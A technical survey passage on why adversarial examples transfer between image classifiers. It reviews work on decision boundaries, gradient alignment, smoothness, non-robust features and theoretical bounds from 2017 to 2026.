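By 2017, researchers usually explained transfer by the similarity of models' decision boundaries, but two observations did not seem to fit. Transfer between two models is often much easier in one direction than in the other, and two models both misclassify an example far more often than they give it the same wrong label. From 2018, researchers looked for other properties that might predict transfer, chiefly the models' loss gradients and how quickly those gradients change. Because the gradient at an image also gives an estimate of where the boundary lies near that image, each proposal needs to be checked for whether it explains anything about transfer that boundary position does not.

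### Two objections

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) argued in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that similar decision boundaries cannot fully explain transfer. Similarity between two boundaries is the same in both directions, but adversarial examples can transfer better from one model to another than in the opposite direction. The researchers took 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all their networks labelled correctly and perturbed them with a five-step attack that follows the surrogate's gradient, changing each pixel value by at most 15 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the share of all perturbed photographs that the target mislabelled.

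| Networks | First to second | Second to first |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 and VGG-13 | 58.7% | 15.9% |
| ResNet-101 and VGG-13 | 41.6% | 10.8% |
| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 | 49.2% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 | 43.4% | 57.2% |
| DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 | 73.6% | 78.5% |
| VGG-13 and VGG-16 | 90.7% | 91.1% |

The paper's text gives 19.1% for VGG-13 to DenseNet-121, but its table shows this is the rate for a single-step attack. The largest gaps were between networks of different designs. Depth also mattered on MNIST, where examples made on a linear classifier fooled a network with eight hidden layers 64.4% of the time, but examples made on that network fooled the linear classifier only 31.2% of the time.

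The two rates in each row come from different perturbations, one set made on each network, so they could differ even if the similarity between the networks were symmetric. Wu and colleagues still used boundaries to explain why accurate networks make better surrogates. They argued that accurate networks all approximate the true division between classes, so their boundaries should be similar. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, examples made on LeNet, an old network with 76.9% accuracy, fooled a ResNet 29.0% of the time. Examples made on a DenseNet with 94.2% accuracy fooled it 72.0% of the time.

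The other objection is that targeted attacks transfer less often than non-targeted ones. If two models' boundaries coincided everywhere, the models would give every adversarial example the same wrong label, and the two kinds of attack would transfer equally often. Liu and colleagues had already found that a label chosen in advance almost never transfers from a single surrogate. Wu and colleagues attacked several networks at once, but their success rates were still so low that they counted an attack as successful if the chosen label was among the target's top five. With four surrogates and a limit of 20 steps per pixel, they met this standard on VGG-13 for 23.2% of the images. Their non-targeted attack, with three of those surrogates and a limit of 15 steps, pushed the correct label out of VGG-13's top five for 42.0%. The comparison is rough because the attacks also used different step sizes.

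This rules out boundaries that coincide completely, but hardly anyone had claimed that they do. A non-targeted attack only has to move the image out of the correct region, whereas a targeted attack has to move it into one particular region out of hundreds, so its success also depends on the boundaries between the wrong labels. Two models can have the same boundary around "cat" and still divide the space outside it differently.

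### Noise in the surrogate's gradient

Wu and colleagues suspected that the surrogate's gradient is partly noise. It can change sharply between one image and an almost identical one, and an attack that follows it exactly will pick up these fluctuations, which the target does not share. Their remedy was to average the gradient g over many slightly altered copies of the image:

G(x) = average of g(x + ξ),

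where ξ is random noise, here with a standard deviation of 15 pixel steps. They measured the cosine between this averaged gradient and the target's own gradient for two pairs of networks. It was larger than the cosine for the raw gradient and kept growing as they averaged over more copies.

They also plotted a slice through one photograph to see the effect on the boundaries. One axis was the averaged gradient of ResNet-34, and the other was what remained of the raw gradient after removing the averaged part. A small step along either axis fooled ResNet-34. A small step along the averaged gradient also changed DenseNet-121's label, but even a large step along the remainder did not.

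Averaging raised the success rates a great deal, although both versions of the attack computed 100 gradients per image:

| Surrogate and target | Raw gradient | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152 | 50.1% | 80.6% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 | 62.2% | 82.2% |
| VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 | 24.1% | 49.2% |
| VGG-13 to ResNet-152 | 14.3% | 33.5% |

With the raw gradient, the transfer rate between DenseNet-121 and VGG-13 was 2.6 times as high in the easier direction as in the other. Averaging the gradient reduced this ratio to 1.7, so noise in VGG-13's gradient probably explains some of the asymmetry, but a gap of 33 percentage points remained after averaging.

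Averaging the gradient changes the direction of the step, and therefore which part of the target's boundary the step can reach, but leaves both networks and their boundaries unchanged. The result is consistent with the surrogate's boundary having the same broad shape as the target's, plus small irregularities of its own. Liu and colleagues had seen one such irregularity, the small hole in VGG-16's correct region.

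### A formula for transfer

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) derived a formula for how much a transferred perturbation raises the target's loss. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the sign of the target's score f(x) gives the predicted label. They used the loss ℓ(x) = −y·f(x), which is negative when the prediction is right and positive when it is wrong.

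The derivation has three steps. First, treat the target's loss as linear near x, so that a perturbation δ changes it to

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ(x).

Second, find the perturbation. The attacker does not know ℓ and uses the surrogate's loss ℓ̂ instead. If that is also roughly linear, the step of length ε that raises it fastest points along its gradient:

δ = ε · ∇ℓ̂(x) / ‖∇ℓ̂(x)‖.

Third, put this δ into the first equation. The target's loss rises by

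Δℓ = ε · (∇ℓ̂·∇ℓ) / ‖∇ℓ̂‖ = ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The increase is the product of the perturbation size, the size of the target's gradient and the gradient alignment. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out. An attacker with access to the target could follow the target's own gradient, which makes cos θ equal to 1. For example, if ε is 1, the target's gradient has size 0.5 and the alignment is 0.3, a transferred attack raises the loss by 0.15 and a direct one by 0.5.

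The target's label changes once its loss reaches zero. For a correctly labelled image the loss starts at −|f(x)|, so the step has to be at least

ε = (|f(x)| / ‖∇ℓ‖) / cos θ.

For a linear classifier, |f(x)| / ‖∇ℓ‖ is the distance to the boundary, and the formula then gives the distance to a flat boundary in a given direction. Demontis and colleagues' account is therefore compatible with an explanation based on boundary position, because it estimates that position from the target's behavior at x. The estimate is exact for linear models and approximate for others.

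An input's distance from the boundary depends on the classifier's score as well as the size of its gradient. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten makes its gradients ten times as large without moving its boundary. Demontis and colleagues warned against comparing gradient sizes across learning algorithms, and in their tests the classifier with the largest gradients was not the easiest to fool.

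### Variability, and tests on ten kinds of surrogate

Demontis and colleagues added a third quantity that does not appear in the product. Suppose an attacker trained the surrogate again and again on fresh samples of data. The variability of the loss landscape at a point is the variance of the surrogate's loss there across these training sets:

V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²,

where E is the average over training sets. An attack searches for a point where the surrogate's loss is high. If V is large, that peak may exist only because of the particular sample, and a target trained on other data may have no peak there. V thus measures how much of what the attack exploits is peculiar to one surrogate, and like gradient size it is only comparable between models trained with the same algorithm.

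They tested this on MNIST's 8s and 9s, using 5,900 images to train each target and a separate 5,900 to train each surrogate. They trained five kinds of model, each with weak and with strong regularisation (penalties such as weight decay that keep a model simple). The three linear kinds were support vector machines (SVMs), logistic regression and ridge classifiers, which fit a linear score by least squares. The other two were SVMs with curved boundaries and small neural networks. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, served only as targets. Every attack limited the perturbation to a fixed straight-line length ε. Error rates are calculated over all 1,000 perturbed test images and averaged over ten repetitions.

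| Model | Own error under direct attack, ε = 1 (weak / strong regularisation) | Mean error of the 12 targets on its examples, ε = 2 (weak / strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 96% / 19% | 22% / 69% |
| Logistic regression | 89% / 60% | 31% / 51% |
| Ridge classifier | 100% / 83% | 21% / 43% |
| Curved SVM | 17% / 10% | 57% / 68% |
| Neural network | 31% / 21% | 56% / 66% |

In every row, strong regularisation made the model harder to fool and its adversarial examples more transferable. Szegedy and colleagues had seen the same pattern with weight decay in 2013, but their more transferable perturbations were also larger. Demontis and colleagues used the same perturbation budget for all surrogates. Adversarial examples from surrogates with lower variability also generally transferred better, although the paper showed this in a plot without giving a correlation.

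The two linear SVMs test the formula well because their boundaries are flat. Examples made on the strongly regularised SVM fooled the weakly regularised one 80% of the time, but the rate was only 11% in the other direction. The gradient alignment was almost the same both ways, 0.32 and 0.35, as expected because a cosine is symmetric. At that angle, a step of length 2 moves the image only about 0.64 to 0.7 closer to the other model's boundary. That was usually enough to cross the weakly regularised SVM's boundary, but the other SVM's boundary was usually farther away. By the same calculation, a step of 5 moves the image 1.75 closer to the strongly regularised SVM's boundary. That step raised its error to 72%, compared with 79% for a direct attack of length 2. Different distances from the images to two flat boundaries are therefore enough to make transfer very asymmetric.

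To test alignment alone, Demontis and colleagues divided each target's error under the transferred attack by its error under a direct attack of the same size. According to the formula, this should remove the effect of the target's gradient size. Across surrogate-target pairs with gradients, alignment correlated with this ratio at 0.91 on MNIST with ε = 1. The correlation was 0.69 on DREBIN, the collection of Android apps, when the attacker could add five features to a malicious app. Alignment accounts for about 83% of the variation between pairs on MNIST and 48% on DREBIN.

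The weaker result on DREBIN is not surprising, because the cosine was derived for attacks limited by Euclidean distance. The DREBIN attacks instead limited the number of changed features, so most of the features that go into the cosine never change. The strong result on MNIST is also limited because six of the ten models with gradients were linear, for which the linear approximation is exact. These correlations also compare averages over images, so a high correlation across pairs of models doesn't mean that alignment can predict which images will transfer.

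Alignment also had a correlation of 0.99 on MNIST with the similarity between the perturbations made on the surrogate and the target. This correlation is even stronger but less informative. Both perturbations come from following gradients, so models with similar gradients will produce similar perturbations almost by construction.

The position of the decision boundary explains how attacks transfer to random forests, which gradient alignment cannot do. A forest's output changes in jumps and is flat in between, so it has no useful gradient to put into the formula. Yet at ε = 1 the forests mislabelled 43 to 54% of the MNIST examples, while the neural networks mislabelled only 3 to 14%. Demontis and colleagues found that the trees had thresholds extremely close to the pixel values of ordinary images. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to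 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The boundary was so near that an attack that changes almost every pixel was likely to cross it. On DREBIN, where an attack changes few features, five changes left the forests' error at 4 to 7%, about the same as without an attack.

### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

*TRS* shows that training models to have perpendicular gradients is not enough to prevent transfer, even if aligned gradients help it. Two boundaries can be very close together and still be perpendicular to each other almost everywhere.

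In two dimensions, one boundary could climb diagonally in tiny steps, like a staircase. A second could follow the same diagonal but go up where the first goes across, and across where the first goes up. Their gradients at corresponding points would be perpendicular, but the boundaries would never be more than about one step apart, so any move that goes well past one would also cross the other.

Smoothness rules this out. At each corner of the staircase, the gradient must turn by 90 degrees within a short distance, which changes a gradient of size 1 by about 1.41. If the turn takes place over a distance s, the smoothness constant β must be at least 1.41/s. Making the steps half as long doubles the smallest possible β, so a limit on β prevents the staircase from being arbitrarily fine.

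The same constant limits the error in Demontis and colleagues' formula, which treats the loss as linear. For a β-smooth model, the error over a step of length ε is at most βε²/2. In the earlier example, the formula predicted a rise of 0.15 for a step of length 1. With β = 0.1, the true rise is between 0.10 and 0.20. With β = 1, it is between −0.35 and 0.65, so the gradient at the original image is almost useless for locating the boundary.

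This also resolves an apparent contradiction. Wu and colleagues and Demontis and colleagues found that smoother surrogates transfer better, whereas *TRS* trains smoother models to reduce transfer. Smoothness makes the gradients at x informative about the whole step. If they are aligned, transfer becomes more certain, and if they are perpendicular, it becomes less likely. (Many ordinary training choices also change a model's smoothness.)

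### The bounds in *TRS*

*TRS* turns this argument into upper and lower limits on transfer. It uses the joint rate, which counts transfers out of all inputs. For an attack that aims at a chosen label, the upper bound is

Pr(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²),

provided the denominator is positive. Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the two models' average losses on ordinary inputs, B is the largest size their gradients can have, and S is the largest cosine between their gradients at any input. The remaining quantity, ℓ_min, is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's chosen label at any input.

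The square root arises because no direction can be close to two gradients that are far apart. The best compromise is the direction halfway between them. If the gradients are perpendicular, this direction is at 45 degrees to each, and a step along it raises each model's loss by 71% of what a step along that model's own gradient would achieve. The attack on both models is therefore weaker, but still possible.

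With invented values of 5 for ℓ_min, 1 for both ε and B, 0.5 for β and 0.1 for each average loss, the bound is 0.2/2.5, or 8%, if the gradients are identical everywhere (S = 1). It is 0.2/2.79, or about 7%, if they are perpendicular (S = 0). Raising β to 3 with perpendicular gradients increases the bound to 68%, so smoothness matters far more than the angle in this example. The 8% bound applies even to identical models, which always share their adversarial examples, so it is low because the step is too short to fool either model often.

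Real networks will rarely satisfy the condition on the denominator. ℓ_min is a minimum over all inputs, so if either model confidently assigns the attacker's label to even one input, ℓ_min is almost zero and the theorem does not apply.

The lower bound has a similar limitation. It has the form C − k√(1 − S′), where S′ is the smallest cosine between the gradients at any input and for any label. *TRS* treats one of the quantities inside C and k as small. If it is zero, neither model makes ordinary errors and the attack never misses the surrogate, the bound can be at most

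1 − √(2 − 2S′).

The lower bound is positive only when S′ is above one half, which means an angle of less than 60 degrees at every input. The average cosines that Liu and colleagues measured on ImageNet were far smaller, so the bound guarantees nothing there, yet most of their large perturbations transferred. Both bounds show which quantities matter and in what direction, but they are not useful for predicting a transfer rate.

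*TRS* also tested the idea by training groups of networks with different penalties. The first group was penalised only for similar gradients. The second was also penalised for large gradients at the training images, and the full method extended that penalty to the area around those images. Under a strong direct attack, the first group's accuracy fell to 0% on both MNIST (ε = 0.1) and CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.01). The second group's accuracy was 73.4% on MNIST and 15.7% on CIFAR-10, and the full method's was 93.0% and 50.5%.

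These figures are accuracies of whole groups under direct attack, not transfer rates. When the researchers measured transfer between members, an older method that penalised only similar gradients reduced it only slightly, while the full method reduced it much more. Part of that reduction may have little to do with differences between the models, because a penalty on large gradients near an image also tends to push the boundary farther from it. Each member then becomes harder to fool with a perturbation of a given size.

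### Do accurate models have to share adversarial examples?

*TRS* also includes a result directly about boundaries. It is meant to show that accurate models must have boundaries close to each other wherever inputs are common, so adversarial examples should transfer between them. The symbols change meaning here, with ε now an error rate and δ a probability.

Take two models for a two-class task, each wrong on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 2ε of those inputs. Now let an attack perturb every input. Suppose that for any set of inputs, the probability of landing in it changes by at most ρ. This largest change is called the total variation distance. Applied to the set where the models disagree, it means they disagree on at most 2ε + ρ of the perturbed inputs. If the attack misses the surrogate with probability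 at most δ, it then misses the target with probability at most

δ + 2ε + ρ,

because with two classes, a target that agrees with a wrong surrogate must also be wrong.

If both models had error rates of 2%, the attack had a 1% chance of failing to fool the surrogate, and ρ were 5%, then at least 90% of the perturbed inputs would fool the target, regardless of how either model was designed.

A value of 5% for ρ is too low. The surrogate mislabels at most 2% of ordinary inputs. If the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged, a successful attack makes the surrogate mislabel at least 99% of perturbed inputs. The probability of landing in the set of inputs it mislabels therefore changes by at least 97 percentage points, so ρ must be at least 97%. The bound on the probability of missing the target is then at least 1 + 4 + 97 = 102%, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 100%.

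The same is true for any other numbers. A successful attack of this kind has ρ ≥ 1 − δ − ε, so the bound is at least 1 + ε. ρ can be small only if the attack turns inputs into ordinary members of the other class, for example by redrawing 3s as convincing 7s and 7s as convincing 3s. Both models would then give the new digit's label and be counted as wrong, but the redrawn digits would not be adversarial examples.

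The theorem is correct, but it does not cover the attacks it was meant to explain. Two models with low error must agree on most ordinary inputs. Successful adversarial examples, however, lie almost entirely in a set where ordinary inputs rarely fall, and accuracy alone does not require the two models' boundaries to match there.

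## 2019 to 2026: how training data makes boundaries alike or different

Two models' boundaries often lie close together near adversarial examples, and accuracy alone does not explain this. One explanation is that the training data contain faint patterns that help predict the label. Any model trained on the data can predict better by using these patterns, so an attacker who reverses them can fool many models at once.

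*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can push that average below zero by changing each image slightly. Ordinary training rewards features only for being useful, so a network may rely on a non-robust feature as readily as on a robust one such as the shape of a cat's ears.

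Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which the data determine the boundary completely. The inputs of the two classes scatter around opposite averages, μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ, which lists the variances of the features and how they vary together. The most accurate classifier is then

label = sign(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ).

If the features are uncorrelated, each one's weight is its average divided by its variance. For example, if feature 1 has class averages of ±1 and a variance of 1, and feature 2 has class averages of ±0.2 and a variance of 0.01, the weights are 1 and 20. The boundary is then almost at right angles to the axis of feature 2 and only 0.25 from each class average. A classifier that used feature 1 alone would have a boundary four times as far away, but it would be wrong 16% of the time instead of about 1%.

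Two models trained on separate large samples of these data would estimate nearly the same averages and variances, so their boundaries would be nearly the same. A perturbation slightly longer than 0.25 would move an average input across both boundaries.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong to a person. They picked a new class for each training image and perturbed the image until an ordinary ResNet-50 assigned it that class. On CIFAR-10 the perturbations had a length of at most 0.5, so a picture of a dog still looked like a dog. They then labelled each perturbed image with its new class, trained a new network on these images, and tested it on unperturbed images with their correct labels.

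In one version, the new class was random. In the other, it was always the next class on the list, so that every dog became, say, a frog. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine kinds of animal.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
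| Perturbed images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The perturbations made on the first network therefore contained information about the real classes that a second network could learn without access to the first one's weights. The Restricted ImageNet result is harder to interpret, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories the dataset draws on are dog breeds.

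The shifted labels are a stricter test because a network that learned from the visible content of those images would call every dog a frog and get almost nothing right on the test set. The CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label for 43.7% of the test images and the shifted one for 16.2%, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the visible content. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, the new network gave the correct label for 5.8% of the test images and the shifted one for 65.5%. Small perturbations rarely change an adversarially trained network's predictions, so perturbations made on it add little that a new network could learn.

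With random labels, part of the accuracy has another source, because an attack that pushes a picture towards "frog" may also make it look slightly more like a frog. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimated that robust features of this kind could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. Such traces are less likely to explain the result with shifted labels, because the much stronger visible content of each image points to the wrong answer.

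Ilyas and colleagues then connected the experiment to transfer. They trained five network designs on the shifted CIFAR-10 labels. They also trained each design in the normal way and attacked it with adversarial examples made on the ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from the perturbed images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's examples, and the same held for attacks aimed at a chosen label. This fits the idea that transfer happens when two networks use the same non-robust features. But five designs is a small sample, and some designs may be better at learning from difficult data of any kind.

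The hypothesis is compatible with explaining transfer by similar decision boundaries, and it adds a reason why the boundaries would be similar. Tramèr and colleagues had found many perpendicular directions that fooled two models at once. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that these directions correspond to non-robust features that both models use.

### Adversarial examples that do not come from the data

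Some adversarial examples do not fit this account. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) described how to construct examples that exploit errors in one classifier rather than a real property of the data. The attack fools one network while avoiding perturbations that also fool a group of others trained in the same way. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these examples, the new network did not learn to classify ordinary images.

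All the networks had learned from the same data, so the data cannot explain why the first network's boundary was close to the image in that direction and the other networks' boundaries were farther away. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result and said their own experiments show that non-robust features are a cause of adversarial examples, but not that they are the only cause.

How common each kind is depends on the size of the perturbation, according to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* by Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026). They use the name "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not add or remove any predictive feature of the data. To identify them, they train four more networks that differ from the attacked one only in their seeds, and average the four networks' outputs, written f̃. They then compute

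JS_Δ = JS(f̃(x), f̃(x′)) / ρ.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The divisor ρ is its average value for pairs of ordinary images from the two classes involved. If an attack turns "cat" into "dog", a value of 1 means the four networks' outputs changed as much as they differ, on average, between real images of a cat and a dog. A value near 0 means the perturbation affected only the attacked network.

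With weak attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, a sizeable share of the successful examples had values near 0. With stronger attacks, most successful examples also changed the other networks' outputs. Crawford and colleagues conclude that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller perturbation than reversing a non-robust feature. A minimum-distance attack may therefore stop at an irregularity that only the surrogate has, which would help explain why such attacks transfer so badly.

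This measure is somewhat circular because it uses transfer between seeds to decide which examples exploit the data. It therefore cannot show by itself that non-robust features cause transfer. Crawford and colleagues also supported the measure by reproducing Nakkiran's finding that networks do not learn to classify ordinary images from non-transferring examples, and by testing how easily small changes to the image undo an attack.

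For the second test, they made ordinary adversarial examples and non-transferring ones, with ε = 16/255 and a randomly chosen wrong label. They then applied the same kinds of random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used to train the network.

| Type of example | Wrong label before the changes | Wrong label after | Original label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 100% | 95.1% | 4.5% |
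| Non-transferring | 98.1% | 3.9% | 85.7% |

The ordinary examples apparently lie in broad regions where the network gives the wrong label. The non-transferring ones apparently lie in small pockets, where almost any change moves them out, like the hole that Liu and colleagues found in the region that VGG-16 labels correctly. The two groups are extremes, since Crawford and colleagues selected the second for its failure to transfer. They expect most examples to fall somewhere in between.

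### Same mistake or a different one

If two models use the same non-robust features, an adversarial example should push both towards the same wrong label. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They sorted attack results by whether the target model made the same mistake as the surrogate, made a different mistake, or was not fooled. On several image datasets, most of the target's errors matched the surrogate's, but a substantial minority did not.

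Waseda and colleagues also measured the distance between the decision boundaries of surrogate and target models on CIFAR-10, pairing each of five surrogates with seven targets. When the boundaries were closer, adversarial examples fooled the target more often, as Tramèr and colleagues had argued, and the two models made the same mistake more often too. The second finding adds less than it seems to, because Waseda and colleagues measure same mistakes as a share of all images, and that share tends to rise whenever the target makes more mistakes of any kind.

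A set of aircraft photographs gives clearer evidence because its 100 classes are similar-looking varieties of aircraft. If the target's wrong labels were random, about 1% of its mistakes would match the surrogate's. In three attacks from a ResNet-18 to a VGG-16 that aimed at a specific wrong class, between 6.0 and 9.8% of the mistakes matched. The share was much higher when the attack could produce any wrong class. In those attacks, when the two models made different mistakes, their wrong labels were often aircraft from the same manufacturer, such as two different Boeings.

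Waseda and colleagues also tried two minimum-distance attacks, whose examples hardly transferred. They did not even transfer to an earlier version of the surrogate, saved at the 80th of 100 passes through the training data. The last 20 passes had moved the boundary farther than the tiny distance by which the attacks overshot it.

Waseda and colleagues argue that two models with nearby boundaries can give different wrong labels because one perturbation can contain several non-robust features, which the models weight differently. They demonstrated this by making single perturbations that pushed one network towards one class and a second network towards another. On CIFAR-10, 95.4% of the perturbed images made a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 each predict the class intended for it. With two ResNet-18s, the figure was still 92.0%.

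They then made two training sets from the same perturbed images, one labelled with the class intended for the ResNet-18 and the other with the class intended for the VGG-16. A new VGG-16 reached a test accuracy of 53.9% on ordinary images when trained on the first set and 71.0% when trained on the second, so the images contained useful patterns for two wrong classes at once. A new ResNet-18 reached 51.3% with the first set but only 10.2%, no better than guessing, with the second. This could mean that it did not use the VGG-16's features. However, a ResNet-18 reached 63.5% when trained on one of the sets made with two VGG-16s, so the failure may also have come from how it trained.

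These perturbations show that features can lead two models to different mistakes. Waseda and colleagues designed them to have this effect, so the perturbations do not show how many of the different mistakes in ordinary attacks arise this way.

A small mathematical example in the paper shows that very different classifiers can be accurate on the same data. It uses 1,000 independent features, each with a mean of 0.11·y and a variance of 1, where y is the label. Each feature alone barely predicts the label, but a weighted sum of them can predict it very accurately. Classifier A gives the features weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000, and classifier B uses the same weights in reverse order. Both are more than 99% accurate on ordinary inputs.

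Suppose an attacker shifts the first 500 features by 0.22 against the true label, which reverses their averages. Classifier A is still right about 93% of the time, but B only about 7%. The two flat boundaries meet at 60 degrees, and each is a distance of about 3 from an average input. The attack moves the input 1.5 towards A's boundary and 4.5 towards B's, so the input usually crosses only B's. When many features are about equally useful, training data can make models vulnerable in the same general way without making them vulnerable to the same perturbation.

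### What linear models must share

*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2019) proves that linear classifiers trained on the same points share some vulnerability. It assumes that a flat boundary can separate the two classes in the training set without error. Among all such boundaries, one has the largest margin, meaning the largest distance to the nearest training point. Let w* be the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary. The theorem states that moving any training point with label y (+1 or −1) far enough along −y·w* changes how every linear classifier that separates the set classifies it.

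The proof rests on a standard fact about w*, which is that it is a weighted sum of the training points:

w* = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0.

Take any other separating classifier, with score w·x + b, a w of length 1 and a margin of γ. Because the αᵢyᵢ add up to zero, we can include b in the sum without changing it, and each yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is at least γ. So

w·w* = Σ αᵢ yᵢ (w·xᵢ + b) ≥ γ Σ αᵢ > 0.

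The other classifier's shortest path to its boundary therefore always points partly along the shared direction. Applying the same equation to w* gives γ* Σ αᵢ = 1, so the cosine of the angle between w and w* is at least γ/γ*. If two classifiers both have at least 90% of the largest possible margin, the data force their boundaries to be alike, because each is within 26 degrees of w* and they are within 52 degrees of each other.

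With small margins the guarantee is weak. A classifier with 1% of the largest margin may need a step along w* that is 100 times as long as its boundary distance, and the theorem sets no limit on the length of the step. (The paper says at one point that a single length works for every training point, but its own formula requires longer steps for points farther from the boundary.)

An attack may miss the shared direction, w*, because an attacker with a linear surrogate follows the surrogate's own direction, w. Two classifiers' directions can each be 60 degrees from w* on opposite sides, which puts them 120 degrees apart. The best attack on one then moves the input away from the other's boundary, even though an attack along w* would fool both.

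Charles and colleagues extended the result to some neural networks with one hidden layer and no negative weights in the last layer. In such a network the region labelled −1 is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Let v be the step from a −1 training point to a +1 training point. If some input in the region could move along v forever without leaving, then by convexity the −1 training point could too. But one step of v takes that point to the +1 training point, which the network labels correctly. So moving any input in the region far enough along v takes it across the boundary, and this holds for every network of this kind that fits the data.

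The direction v also works on linear classifiers, but w* is not guaranteed to work on these networks. The theorem covers only inputs with label −1. Because v is the difference between two real training examples, the perturbation can be large enough to see.

### Models of data on a curved surface

Other theories start from the shape of the data instead of the form of the classifier. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) assumes that a smooth function g generates each image from a list of random, normally distributed numbers z. Suppose that two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the generated images. Then a perturbation of size η that fools both exists with probability at least

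1 − √(π/2) · e^(−s²/2) − 2δ,

where s is how far z can move before the image changes by more than η. If s is 3 and each model has an error rate of 2%, δ is at most 4% and the bound is about 91%. Having to fool two models rather than one costs only the 2δ. The result depends on the high dimension of the data, which places a large share of inputs close to any boundary at all. Ilyas and colleagues object that such theories cannot fully explain real data sets, because adversarial training does produce reasonably robust classifiers for them.

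In *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Chen and Liu (2023) assume that ordinary images lie on a curved surface M with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. It helps to picture a sheet of paper hanging in a room, with cats in one area of the sheet and dogs in another. The classifier is a product of two parts,

f(x) = f_b(x) · φ(x).

The sign of f_b depends on whether x is closer to the area that the model has learned as "cat" or the one it has learned as "dog". The other part depends on the distance from the sheet:

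φ(x) = (r − dist(x, M)) / (r + dist(x, M)).

φ is 1 on the sheet, 0 at a distance r from it, and negative farther out, which reverses the label. The classifier can therefore label every ordinary image correctly and still mislabel an image once it moves more than r off the sheet.

Suppose the surrogate and target have the same φ but may have learned different areas, and the areas for cats and dogs are far apart compared with the allowed perturbation. Chen and Liu prove that, for any image within the areas the surrogate has learned, all of the surrogate's adversarial examples transfer to the target. The allowed perturbation is too small to change the sign of f_b in either model, so the label can change only where φ changes sign, which happens at the same place in both. This holds even if the surrogate mislabels the image.

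Chen and Liu present this as an advantage over the similar-boundaries explanation, because inaccurate surrogates have produced transferable examples in practice. But they assume that the part of the boundary the attack crosses is identical in both classifiers. The classifiers differ only in where they divide cats from dogs on the sheet, and a short step off the sheet never reaches that dividing line. The theorem therefore supports a more local version of the boundary explanation, in which only the boundary near the image has to match.

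They also construct a case where transfer fails, by replacing φ with a function that protects the space directly above and below the areas each model has learned. The weak spots are then near the edges of those areas, so two models trained on different parts of the sheet have weak spots in different places. For an image well inside the true cat or dog area that the surrogate has learned, none of the surrogate's adversarial examples transfer.

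Tight folds in the sheet can also leave some images with no adversarial examples off the sheet. A step away from one part of the sheet leads towards another, so these images never reach a distance r from the sheet within the allowed perturbation. Chen and Liu prove that every image has an adversarial example off the sheet if r is smaller than Δ, a constant that measures how thick a layer around the sheet can be before it overlaps itself. They suggest that folds partly explain why transfer attacks often fail.

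Both cases are constructions, so they show what can happen but not how often. Chen and Liu also approximated their classifiers closely with standard neural networks. For these networks, they could prove only that a transferred example removes nearly all of the target's confidence, not that it changes the label.

### A new sample from the same source

The training data of two models can differ in two ways, which may affect their decision boundaries very differently. The models may learn from different samples of the same distribution, such as two random halves of one photo collection, or from different distributions, as when two deepfake detectors train on different kinds of forgery.

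Charles and colleagues' second main theorem covers two linear classifiers trained on separate sets of n points from the same distribution. It assumes that inputs and weights are bounded, that the training runs are independent, and that each classifier labels all but a share ρ of its own training points correctly, with a score of at least 1 in absolute value. With probability at least 1 − 4/n², a single direction then fools both classifiers on a large subset of the two training sets. As n grows, the minimum share of each set guaranteed to be in this subset approaches 1 − 2ρ, or 90% if ρ is 5%.

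The argument combines generalisation with the earlier theorem. A classifier that does well on its own large sample also does well on another sample from the same source, so both classifiers label a large set of points correctly. Both are therefore linear classifiers that separate this set, and the direction they share is the set's w*.

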